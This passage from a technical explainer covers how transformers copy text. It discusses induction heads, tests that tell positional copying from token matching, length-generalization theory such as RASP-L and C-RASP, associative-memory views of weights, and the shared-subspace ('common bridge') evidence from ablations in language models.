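The ordinary one-layer model copied from roughly the last ten letters, favoring recent ones, and avoided repeating the current letter. A one-layer model with smeared keys, which blend each position's key with the previous one, mostly copied the letter five places back and avoided the last three or so letters. Five places back is correct because the next letter comes six places after its earlier copy. The two-layer model was harder to interpret. One first-layer head seemed to feed the second layer's keys, as in an induction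 circuit, but the model also suppressed the last four to six letters and seemed to copy only from the first block.

Suppression helps here because the blocks are short. A model that rules out three of six letters will guess right a third of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ruling out three tokens would barely improve its guesses. Suppression also causes errors on blocks such as `AABBCC`, where letters appear twice in a row. On these, the loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 nats in the smeared-key model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model. Neither model copied perfectly even on ordinary blocks. If the loss is an average over the 23 letters after the first, a perfect copier would score about 0.71, because only the other five letters of the first block are unpredictable.

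The two models had similar losses on ordinary blocks but behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. The researcher gave both models twelve different letters, such as `XYZRSTABCDEF`, and measured the loss on two possible continuations.

| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| First six letters, twice (`XYZRSTXYZRST`) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Last six letters, twice (`ABCDEFABCDEF`) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

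A model that matched on the current letter would predict at least ten of the twelve letters in either continuation. The two-layer model's loss of 6.42 is about twice the loss from guessing at random among 26 letters, so it must have assigned high probability to other letters. It was therefore not simply matching on the current letter, even though it had two layers and signs of K-composition. The five-back rule also does not fully describe the smeared-key model. The rule predicts every letter of the second continuation but only the last six of the first, yet the model's loss on the first was still fairly low.

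A single fixed distance stops working once the block length varies. An experiment from 2026 used blocks of 16 to 48 tokens from a vocabulary of 256 and compared three arrangements of two attention heads. In one, the heads worked side by side in a single layer. In another they were in separate layers. In the third they shared a layer, but the second head could read the first head's output. (Whether that still counts as one layer is a matter of definition.)

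With the heads side by side, the loss fell from about 5.7 nats to 2.8, the loss from guessing evenly among 16 tokens, and stayed there. Both heads spread their attention over a wide region about one block back, which often included the right token but did not single it out. In the other two arrangements, the heads learned to attend to the right token. The improvement therefore seems to come from having two heads in sequence, whether or not they are in separate layers.

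A reader of this work objected that because the sequences were periodic, a model could work out the block length and copy by position alone. The researcher replied that attention patterns, induction scores and ablations would distinguish the two methods, but the first two can't do so alone, because a precise period-tracker and a matching head would attend to the same position. The QK circuit gives better evidence. In both successful models, its token-by-token table had a clear diagonal, meaning that equal tokens attracted attention. Corrupting the keys also did more damage than corrupting the queries or values, although keys can carry information about position as well as identity.

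### Tests that separate position from matching

The simplest test of whether a model copies by position or by matching letters uses the first letter of the second block. After `q f m a`, no letter has occurred twice, so a matching head has no earlier match to copy from. A head that copies from a fixed distance can still predict `q`. If a model trained on blocks of constant length predicts this letter reliably, it must be using position, at least for that letter.

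Copying by position and copying by matching differ little in average loss. For a block of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, written twice, perfect copying by position gives 2.08 nats per token and matching gives at best 2.16. This gap is easy to overlook in a training curve, so it is better to measure the loss at each position. The test does not work if a separator marks the start of the copy, since a model can learn to return to the first token whenever it reaches the separator.

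A model could also predict the first letter by position and the rest by matching. Other tests must therefore use sequences where the two methods predict different letters later in the copy. The examples below are for a model trained on blocks of four letters.

| Change | Input so far | Copying from four places before the next letter | Matching the current letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at the start of the second block | `q f m a` | `q` | No prediction |
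| Shorter block | `q f m q f` | `f` | `m` |
| Extra letter between the blocks | `q f m a t q` | `m` | `f` |
| Wrong letter planted in the second block | `q f m a q f q` | `a` | `f` |

In the last row, the planted `q` leaves all distances unchanged but makes a matching head attend to the wrong position. When the methods conflict like this, each predicts a specific token, so the model's probabilities show how much it relies on each method.

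Putting random letters in front of the whole sequence also helps, because it moves every token to a new position but leaves the distance between the two copies unchanged. A model that learned a separate rule for each position will fail once the sequence extends past the positions it saw in training. The shift is also a control for tests with longer blocks, since a model that fails those may have learned to match, but with position encodings that don't work at unfamiliar positions.

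An experimenter can build these variations into training. Song and colleagues, for instance, plant segments that vary in length, location and distance from their copies, so no fixed distance fits them all.

### Matching on several tokens

Matching on a single token can be ambiguous when tokens repeat within the string. Suppose a model is copying `A B C A B D` and has so far written `A B C A B`. The current letter, `B`, occurs twice in the original, followed once by `C` and once by `D`. Matching on `A B` doesn't help, because `A` precedes `B` both times. (If the model also searches the part it has already written, it finds another `A B C` there, which favors the wrong answer.) The model has to match on `C A B` to identify `D` as the next letter.

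Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by matching n-grams, which are runs of $n$ tokens. Its first layer combines the last $n$ tokens into one vector, and its second layer finds an earlier position with the same combination and copies the token that comes next. For this they designed a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, while others attend to the whole input without position information.

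They proved that for strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ tokens, with $2n \le L \le D^n$, the probability that such a transformer fails is lower than the probability that a string contains a repeated n-gram. The required vector size grows in proportion to $n \log D$. For random strings, increasing $n$ by one divides the bound on the failure rate by $D$. The network therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

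This shows what a transformer could do. To test what a trained one did, they took random strings and overwrote one n-gram with a copy of another from the same string. The two copies were usually followed by different tokens. To tell these places apart, a model must compare more than $n$ tokens, which is usually enough. Accuracy stayed about the same for copied n-grams of up to four tokens and began to fall at five. The model's performance also matched that of a rule that always looks up the last five tokens.

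Five is a plausible number of letters for such a model to learn to compare. In a random string of 50 letters drawn from an alphabet of 26, the chance that a run of letters repeats is at most about 14% for runs of three, 0.5% for runs of four and 0.02% for runs of five. A model trained on strings of that length would gain almost nothing from comparing more than five.

This evidence is behavioral and does not identify the heads involved. The model also used Hard-ALiBi, which was designed for this algorithm, and models with other encodings may match differently. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000, those with Hard-ALiBi copied almost perfectly at all lengths. Transformers with ALiBi or no position encoding did worse on long strings, and those with RoPE did much worse still.

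### Why unique tokens make longer copies easier

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) tested it on seven tasks, using transformers with learned position encodings. The researchers sampled training lengths uniformly from one to a maximum and shifted the examples within the context so that the models would see every position in training. They counted an output as correct only if all of it was right.

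| Task | Example | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | `2 5 > 2 3 4 5` | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | `a b b c b a c b > b` | After training on up to 10 symbols, a median of 50% right at 60 |
| Copy, no symbol repeated | `a c d b > a c d b` | After training on up to 40 symbols, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | `4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12` | Strong at length 50 after training on up to 35 or more |
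| Copy, only two symbols | `a b a > a b a` | Failed to generalize |
| Addition | `5 4 + 3 7 > 9 1` | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | `0 0 1 1 0 > even` | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The two copy tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat. If every symbol is unique, the current one has exactly one match in the original, and an induction head works at any length. With two symbols, nearly every match is ambiguous. Matching on longer runs of tokens helps, but the runs must be much longer than with 26 letters. For a string of 50 random bits, the bound of Jelassi and colleagues falls below 1% only at runs of 18, compared with runs of four for letters. The required run also grows with string length, so a model that matches just enough tokens for its training strings will match too few for longer ones.

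Positional copying doesn't solve this problem either. In the two copy tasks, each letter's copy comes $L+1$ places after the original, where $L$ is the length of the string and the extra place is for the separator. Because this distance varies between strings, the model would have to find the string's length, or count the letters it has already written, and use the result to choose a position.

### From RASP-L to C-RASP

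Zhou and colleagues turned this contrast into a general prediction using RASP, an existing programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. Each line of a RASP program either changes every position separately or, like an attention head, selects earlier positions by comparing keys with queries and averages their values. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighboring one, but it can't add or divide positions.

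The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on its training data will probably generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length and that solution has a short RASP-L program. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on longer inputs. Varied data rules out shortcuts like the ones that constant block lengths allow. In the counting task, for example, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

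Induction heads and copying without repeats both have simple RASP-L programs. Copying with only two symbols needs arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about which tasks generalize, and they did not claim that trained weights resemble the program.

The best evidence for it comes from altering tasks to make them easier to write in RASP-L. In ordinary addition, a model has to find the digits that line up with each other. The researchers put a marker letter before each digit and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became `a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9`. A model can then find both units digits by looking for the two earlier `b`s, much as in copying. After training on numbers of more than 40 digits, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran the whole length. With the markers but the answer in its usual order, models learned such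 long carries only when the training data included many long carries.

The conjecture had no proof, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for a fully defined language. They extended C-RASP, in which a program can check the token at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, and add or compare the counts. A program can use position only through patterns that repeat at regular intervals, such as odd and even positions, and through relations that reach back no more than a fixed distance. These relations include "the token one place back", so the first half of an induction circuit is allowed.

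They proved that any task with a C-RASP program of this kind will eventually generalize under an idealized training procedure. For each maximum length $n$, the procedure picks from the transformers that give the correct output on every input up to length $n/2$, choosing one that nearly minimizes a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention that depends on position alone. Once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length $n$.

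These are strong assumptions. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and does not search for the minimum of that penalty. The proof also covers only models with a learned encoding for each position or no position encoding, and requires that position affect the model's internal computation only through distance. It doesn't establish how large $n$ must be.

The guarantee covers copying when each token occurs once, but no C-RASP program of this kind can copy arbitrary strings. The proof gives the first half of an input to Alice and the second half to Bob, similar to the proof by Sanford and colleagues for one-layer models. For a transformer restricted in its use of position in this way, Alice can send Bob everything he needs in a number of bits proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the length of her half. But if Bob has to copy an arbitrary $N$-bit string from Alice, he needs all $N$ bits.

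The result is consistent with the long copies reported by Jelassi and colleagues. Their strings were random, and a random string of 1,000 letters seldom contains the same five-letter run twice, so a rule that compares five letters will work on most such strings and fail on others.

Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. They chose the training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so the test was somewhat easier than the gap between 50 and 101 suggests. The models' successes and failures matched the C-RASP predictions on eight algorithmic tasks, including both kinds of copying, and on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize.

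Work from 2026 has made the theory more precise, mostly for tasks other than copying. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs and gives an efficient way to check. The theory can distinguish very similar languages, such as strings built from `ab` and `bbaa` and strings built from `ab` and `aabb`, on which trained transformers behave very differently. The result does not cover checking whether one half of a string repeats the other, because strings with this property do not form a regular language. Recognizing them requires storing a string of any length, which no fixed number of states can do.

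Transformers can also fail to learn a task that has a C-RASP program. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, discuss a version of parity that allows only a limited number of `a`s. For any limit, a program can list the allowed even counts, yet trained models fail to generalize even when the limit is around 50. They proved that for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the shortest program. The list gets longer as the limit rises, so the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the limit. A program that only checks whether there are more than 50 `a`s is much shorter, because it just has to store the number 50. The result makes the failure on parity less surprising, but it is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that so many examples are necessary.

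Zhou and colleagues left open whether trained models contain such programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting them from trained transformers, and reports that small models that generalize to longer inputs can implement simple RASP-like algorithms. This is more direct evidence than performance on longer inputs, though so far it covers only small models and formal problems.

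### A task that requires matching

An experimenter can design a task that excludes shortcuts instead of testing for them afterward. Gonon and colleagues did this with their Gaussian Match-and-Copy task, in which a model must find the match for a noisy query in a list of random vectors and predict the vector that follows the match.

Each part of the design blocks a shortcut. The matching vector and the one after it are independent, so the model can't memorize which vector follows which. The match can be anywhere in the list except at the end, so the model can't rely on copying from a fixed distance. All the vectors, including the query, follow the same distribution, so the matching vector doesn't stand out on its own. The model can find it only by comparing the query with the vectors in the list.

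Other copy tasks are less strict. If the same few trigger tokens appear in every sequence, a model can memorize them and develop a circuit that works only for those triggers. If the vector a head must find has a different average from the rest, the head can recognize it without comparing it to anything.

A list of eight vectors has seven candidates for the vector to copy. A model that ignores the query can do no better than predict their average, which gives a squared error of about 0.87 per coordinate, of which noise in the target accounts for only 0.01. A model with an error far below 0.87 must therefore be using the query.

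Gonon and colleagues gave each head three scores between 0 and 1. The previous-token score is the head's average attention to the token one place back. The first induction score is its attention from the query to the vector after the hidden match, and the second uses a repeated sequence, like the standard test. For a list of eight, an untrained head scores about 0.34, 0.13 and 0.09, so a previous-token score of 0.3 is not evidence of a previous-token head. After successful training, the best heads scored close to 1 on all three. In their two-layer models, the previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads in the second.

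The score based on the hidden match is more informative than the one on repeated sequences, because the match has no fixed distance from the query. Neither score shows how the head finds its target. An earlier head could also locate the match, and a later head could then move one place on from it, an alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2. The strong previous-token heads make this less likely, but ablating them would be a better test.

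One-layer models never solved the task. Their head scores rose a little during training, but their loss never showed the drop seen in deeper models. Positional copying, by contrast, needs only one ordinary layer. Training a one-layer model is therefore a good first check on a new copy task, and it takes little compute. If the model succeeds, a mechanism simpler than an induction circuit can probably solve the task.

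## What information passes between the heads of a copying circuit?

At each position, a previous-token head has to pass on only the identity of the preceding token. To do this, it must locate the previous position and write that token's identity in a form that the induction head's keys can use. Both steps are harder than in the two-slot example, because a trained model has no ready-made pointer to the previous position and no empty slots.

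### How a head finds the previous position

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 numbers. It adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and these vectors form a helix when plotted along their three most important directions. A previous-token head could find the previous token by learning the order of these vectors. To test whether heads rely on this, one researcher averaged the vectors in groups of ten, which gave ten neighboring tokens the same position vector. The model still repeated `apple orange` and `orange apple` in the right order with 99% confidence, and its main previous-token heads attended as before. Performance broke down only when each group contained about 50 to 100 positions.

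The model gets the missing information from the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. If an early head attends evenly to every token up to and including the current one, the first token gets a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$. Its share of the head's output therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, which reveals the position. Some early heads in GPT-2 small do attend roughly evenly. In one experiment, blocking every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 (counting from 0) disrupted a previous-token head in layer 4, although the position vectors were intact.

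The researcher filled the whole context with one repeated token to isolate the position information that later layers receive, so any difference between the vectors comes from position alone. By layer 2 the vectors still form a helix in nearly the same subspace, but the helix differs from the original.

The early previous-token heads use this helix indirectly. Near the current token, their attention scores rise steadily with position, which would favor the current token because it is the latest one available. But these heads also give a lower score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token is the latest one without a penalty.

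In an invented example, the attention score rises by 2 with each position. Without a penalty, the current token gets 86% of the attention and the previous one 12%. If a match with the current token lowers the score by 6, the previous token gets 85%. The method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then applies to both copies and most of the attention goes to the token two places back.

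Head 11 in layer 4 picks out the previous token much more precisely than the early heads do. In two of the early heads, the second most attended distance gets about a third as much attention as the previous token, on average. In head 11, it gets about 1% as much. Head 11 raises the previous token's score directly, apparently by combining what several early heads have written. Averaging the position information in groups of ten just before layer 4 barely affects this head, while the same edit before layer 2 badly damages an early head. Head 11 has trouble with repeated tokens, as expected if its information comes from heads that penalize matches.

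The researcher also tested whether copying depends on this head. After a prompt that contained `ninja turtle pirate` and then `ninja` again, GPT-2 small gave `turtle` a probability of 99%. The researcher edited the head's attention so that the position of `pirate`, not `turtle`, recorded `ninja` as its predecessor, and doubled the head's output. The probability of `pirate` rose to 65% and that of `turtle` fell to 26%. Later heads therefore use this record, though the doubling makes it hard to say how much the normal prediction depends on this head.

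A small copying model can use its position encodings more directly, but it may not need them. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Neel Nanda trained a toy transformer without position encodings to output the previous token. Two layers were enough for it to recover the position information. Nanda calls this a small, self-contained toy question, but the result agrees with the GPT-2 finding that a model can get word order from the causal mask, which stops it from attending to later tokens.

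### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues describe the contents of a copying circuit as a set of stored pairs. An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives the matching key. A matrix can work this way if it is a sum of outer products:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a key, each $v_j$ is an item, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and the items are too, then $v_j^\top W u_i$ is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions are only nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so every lookup picks up some noise from the other pairs.

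Consider the sequence `A B C A`. Let $e_A$ be the embedding of `A`, and let $r_A$ be the vector that the previous-token head writes when it attends to `A`. The position of `B` then contains $r_A$ and the position of `C` contains $r_B$. The second layer has to link each token to its rewritten form, which takes the matrix

$$K = e_A r_A^\top + e_B r_B^\top + e_C r_C^\top.$$

With orthogonal vectors, the current `A` gives the position of `B` a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0. Now suppose that any two embeddings overlap by 1/8, and any two rewritten vectors do too, but embeddings and rewritten vectors do not overlap each other. The scores for `B` and `C` become

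$$e_A^\top K r_A = 1 + \tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{1}{64} = 1.03, \qquad e_A^\top K r_B = \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{64} = 0.27.$$

The wrong position now has a positive score, but multiplying $K$ by 10 widens the gap between its score and that of `B` to 7.7, so the softmax gives `B` 99.9% of the attention.

Training also tends to produce a sum of outer products. Bietti and colleagues show this for a single matrix between fixed embeddings, trained with the cross-entropy loss. Each step of gradient descent adds the outer product of an input and an output vector, weighted by how far the predicted probability of that output falls short of its true frequency.

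To test the idea on copying, they simplified a two-layer transformer with one head per layer until each trained matrix served a single function. They used the trigger task described earlier, with a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of 256 characters. They fixed the 128-dimensional token, position and output vectors at random values, along with the first head's value and output matrices. Multiplying an embedding by a fixed random matrix gives a vector nearly orthogonal to the original, so "previous token A" and "current token A" get different directions without any training. With these parts fixed, the copying circuit has three matrices left to learn.

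| Matrix | Ideal contents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer keys | $\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$ | Link each position to the one before it |
| Second-layer keys | $\sum_k e_k\, r_k^\top$ | Link each token to its rewritten form |
| Second-layer output | $\sum_k u_k\, (W_V e_k)^\top$ | Link each attended token to its own logit |

Here $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$, $u_k$ is the output vector for token $k$, and $W_V$ is the second head's fixed value matrix. A linear layer after the attention stores the ordinary letter statistics. The sum in the second row includes only trigger tokens, so a model trained with the same triggers in every sequence copies only after those triggers.

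Recall, the share of keys for which the correct item gets the highest score, shows whether training filled the matrices this way. By this measure, all three memories formed, though some links were stronger than others. In the second-layer keys, capital letters had weaker links than lowercase ones, probably because they are rarer in Shakespeare and so served less often as triggers. Links between late positions were also weak. The previous-token head only has to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early.

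The output memory forms first, then the second-layer keys, and finally the first-layer keys. The researchers tested this order by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn alone, but the key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its links. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified version with one trigger and unlimited data, three gradient steps in this order are enough to store the right pairs.

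In their proof, both heads start by attending almost evenly to all earlier tokens. When a trigger recurs, the correct output is certain to be in the context, while any other token may be missing. Averaged over many sequences, this difference is enough to link each token to its own logit. Predictions still stay close to chance because averaging evenly over the context does not single out the answer.

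Once the output links exist, more attention to the answer's position lowers the loss. The first head's even average at that position already contains the trigger, less diluted than at later positions, so the gradient links the trigger to its rewritten form. But the average at every position after the trigger also contains some of it, so the second head attends to all of them. The first head learns to attend only to the previous token because this removes the ambiguity.

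The researchers saw similar recall in a more realistic version with trained embeddings, an MLP and layer normalization. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token behavior, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior, which makes the stored pairs harder to assign to a particular matrix. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also reports a relatively simple, interpretable structure in the weights that implement an induction head, so the finding of simple structure does not depend on one task.

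### A shared subspace between the heads

In that simplified model, one head's fixed matrices determine which directions carry the previous token, and the next head learns to use them. Song and colleagues studied a model that had to learn both the directions and how to use them. It has two layers with one head each, no MLPs, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on segments planted twice in noise and tested it on longer segments with a different token distribution.

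At first the model learned only which tokens are common. Its error fell on sequences like those in training but not on unfamiliar ones. Around step 2,000 both errors dropped sharply, which means the model had started to copy by a rule that did not depend on the training distribution. Adding an MLP, or using four layers of four heads or eight layers of eight heads, gave a similar drop.

Two scores measure the connection between the heads by comparing the first head's OV circuit with the second head's QK circuit. The diagonal score measures how much the diagonal of the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ stands out from its other entries. If this product is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, the second head matches equal tokens, as with the matrix $M$ described earlier. The other score takes the ten most important directions each circuit uses and finds the best alignment between the two sets. Both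 scores jumped at the same time as accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences.

The alignment score uses the best-matching pair of directions, so two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would already score roughly 0.7 out of 1. The jump in the score is therefore more informative than its final value. The jump also appeared when the researchers averaged over all the directions or chose anywhere from 5 to 20 of them.

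The two heads had the expected roles. The first attended to the previous position even among uniformly random tokens, so it relied on position rather than likely letter pairs. The second matched tokens. This was tested by sending each token's embedding through the first head's OV circuit and checking whether the same token gave the result the highest score in the second head.

This structure formed only when the planted segments were varied enough. When the researchers drew segments from a fixed pool, the model took longer to generalize with a pool of 750 than with 1,000, and with fewer than about 740 it failed to generalize within the budget of 20,000 steps. This threshold applies only to this model, and longer training might lower it. When a model that had memorized a pool of 100 segments received an unfamiliar sequence, both of its heads attended along fixed diagonals unrelated to the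 repetition.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) varies how much irrelevant text surrounds a trigger, rather than varying the repeated content. In its training sequences, the stretches of irrelevant tokens before and after the first trigger always have equal length, so a model can find the answer from position alone. In the test sequences the lengths differ, so this shortcut leads to the wrong position. According to the paper's title, data diversity influences which algorithm a transformer learns. In both designs, a narrow training set allows the model a simpler solution than matching.

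### The common bridge hypothesis in language models

Song and colleagues propose that large models use the same arrangement with many heads at once. In their common bridge representation hypothesis, the earlier heads relevant to a task all write into one low-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{V}$, and the relevant later heads all read from it:

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathrm{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \mathrm{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

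for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. The equation describes an ideal case that trained models would only approximate.

If the heads share a bridge, swapping parts between them should do little harm. The researchers tested this in GPT-2 and in larger models of up to 9 billion parameters, using random blocks of tokens that each appeared three times. They selected an average of about nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. Shuffling the QK circuits among the induction heads only mildly reduced the probability of the correct token, but replacing them with QK circuits from random other heads reduced it a lot. Doing the same with the OV circuits of the previous-token heads gave the same result.

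This result is somewhat circular because the researchers chose heads whose circuits matched well in pairs. Still, pairs that each used a private subspace would have passed that selection and then failed the shuffle. A different problem affects models such as Falcon-7B, where all the heads in a layer share one key matrix. All ten induction heads selected in that model are in the same layer, so they read keys through the same subspace whether or not the hypothesis is true. GPT-2's heads don't share a key matrix, so its result avoids this problem.

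They also edited the bridge subspace itself. They estimated it from the induction heads' QK circuits, using 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 5% of the dimensions in the other models. They then changed the QK circuits of the quarter of heads with the highest induction scores. Accuracy fell slightly when these heads could use only the bridge to compute attention, and heavily when they could use everything except the bridge. A small part of the residual stream therefore contains most of the information these heads use to find the right position.

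Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Talking Heads*. They found that heads in language models pass information through low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, and that they could predict some of these connections from the weights alone. They also found that the model has trouble copying the right item from its context when many items occupy the same small subspace.

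Song and colleagues also tested how much language models rely on induction heads in less artificial tasks. In one task, the prompt describes two people going to the station and one of them giving a basketball to someone, and the model has to name the other person. In another, the prompt lists objects labeled as a sport, a plant or an animal, and the model has to label a new one. The researchers also made versions of these tasks with arbitrary symbols such as `&^` in place of the names and categories. Removing the 50 strongest induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the symbol versions, while removing 50 random heads reduced it much less. Accuracy on the ordinary versions barely changed, perhaps because the models could use what they had memorized.

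They ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with worked solutions in the prompt. A second version kept the structure of 12 of these problems but randomized the numbers and replaced names with symbols.

| Model and number of heads removed | Problems | No heads removed | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, 50 heads | Original | 11% | 1% | 7% |
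| Llama2-7B, 50 heads | Randomized | 29% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama2-70B, 250 heads | Original | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama2-70B, 250 heads | Randomized | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B, 250 heads | Original | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B, 250 heads | Randomized | 96% | 51% | 94% |

In both 70-billion-parameter models, 250 heads are about 5% of all heads. Llama3-70B was the most robust, and removing its top 100 induction heads had no clear effect on either version. The researchers suggest that step-by-step solutions depend on copying because the model has to reuse intermediate results. These removals show that the heads matter, but they do not show how information passes between them. The evidence for a common bridge comes from the shuffling and subspace experiments, and the researchers note that other composition mechanisms may exist.

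### Can a narrow head carry a token's identity?

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each of its heads passes information through only 64 dimensions. At most 64 directions can be orthogonal, so a head cannot give every token its own orthogonal direction. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{64} = 1/8$. One researcher used numbers like these to argue that the usual account of induction heads is incomplete, because it assumes that copying works equally well for any pair of tokens.

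Sixty-four numbers can easily hold the 15.6 bits needed to name one token out of 50,257, so the main concern is interference between tokens. To estimate its effect, suppose that every token has a random direction in 64 dimensions and that the head delivers the direction of `B` perfectly. The closest of the other 50,256 tokens will have an overlap of about one half with `B`, so `B` still gets the highest logit. If each logit is 15 times the overlap, `B` gets a probability of about 92%, compared with 98.5% if all the directions were orthogonal. With random directions and a factor of 20, it gets 99.8%.

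Results on associative memories also support this. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that memories with random embeddings can store about as many associations as they have parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the readout picks the highest-scoring item. But those factors can be large. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), the earlier guarantee for a simple $d \times d$ memory with $n$ associations required $d^2 \gg n (\log n)^4$. For $d = 768$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, the left side is about 590,000 and the right side is about 690 million.

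Copying can still work when that condition is not met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition also covers arbitrary pairings, while copying only pairs each token with itself. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so a head can copy by passing on a compressed version of the embedding, without storing 50,257 unrelated facts.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways. Real embeddings are not random, because similar tokens often have similar vectors. If another token's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with that of `B`, a factor of 20 leaves a gap of only 2 between their logits, and the other token gets 14% as much probability as `B`. The position of `B` also contains the identity of `A` and whatever else earlier layers have written there, and some of that will leak into the copy.

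The researcher who raised the objection described two ways a model might cope with limited space after the sequence `A B ... A`. In one, each token has its own compressed region. `B` uses only part of the residual stream at its position, and the previous-token head writes a compressed `A` into the rest. The induction head then copies `B` through its narrow OV circuit. `A` can lose a lot of detail because a rough match is often good enough, but `B` must stay almost intact for the model to predict it.

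The other is cancellation. The previous-token head writes `A` with its sign reversed, so the position of `B` contains roughly $B - A$. The induction head uses this vector both to find the match and as the content to copy. The final position already contains `A`, so the sum is

$$(B - A) + A = B.$$

This needs no separate region for the previous token, but both tokens must survive the trip. If `A` comes through distorted, it won't cancel.

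To compare these hypotheses, the researcher used a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer and 256 dimensions, which gives each head only 32. The test sequences contained `A B`, ten random tokens and another `A`. In the control sequences, the researcher shuffled everything before the final `A`, so that `B` almost never followed the earlier one. The measure, called induction strength, is the difference in the log odds of `B` between the two:

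$$S = \log \frac{P_{\text{ind}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{ind}}(B)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}.$$

For example, an increase in probability from 1% to 50% gives a strength of 4.6. The researcher measured the average strength for each of 10,000 tokens in the role of `A` and in the role of `B`, using 256 sequences for each role.

Induction strength was fairly high for almost every token, so the model had not saved space by handling only a small set of them. But it varied widely between tokens, and about as widely for `A` as for `B`. If the model used separate compressed regions, the variation should be greater for `B`, whose details matter more. Relative to random tokens, the model also raised the probability of tokens similar to `B`, by about half as much as it did for `B`. This increase dropped sharply from `B` to its nearest neighbor, but only slightly from there to its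 fifteenth neighbor. The researcher concluded that neither hypothesis explained the behavior well.

These results are evidence against perfect copying, but weaker evidence about the cause. Tokens can differ in induction strength for reasons unrelated to limited space. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, links were stronger for common characters than for rare ones, even though the vocabulary had only 65 characters. Geometry could also explain the pattern among neighbors. A token's similarity to itself is 1, while its similarity to its nearest neighbor may be much lower and can then fall slowly across more distant neighbors. Plotting induction strength against similarity instead of rank would show whether the pattern needs any further explanation.

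The common bridge does not answer the question either, because it concerns only how `A` reaches the induction heads' keys, while `B` passes through their OV circuits. Several heads could each carry a different compressed version of `B`. Seven heads of 64 dimensions would together have up to 448 dimensions, which would reduce the typical overlap from 1/8 to about 1/21. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) makes a related argument about keys and queries. It finds that when embeddings are compressed, dividing a fixed total key width among many small heads reduces interference and lets a layer distinguish more relations.

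Small copying models have a mild version of the same problem. The model of Song and colleagues has 64 tokens and 64 dimensions, but separate orthogonal directions for the current and the previous token would need 128. It still copies well, so its representations must overlap. Because its vocabulary is small enough for a researcher to check every token, such a model would be good for testing the cancellation hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the induction head should lower the logit of `A` while it raises that of `B`. Copying from separate regions would raise `B` and leave `A` roughly unchanged.

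## What do feature-extraction methods find in copying circuits?

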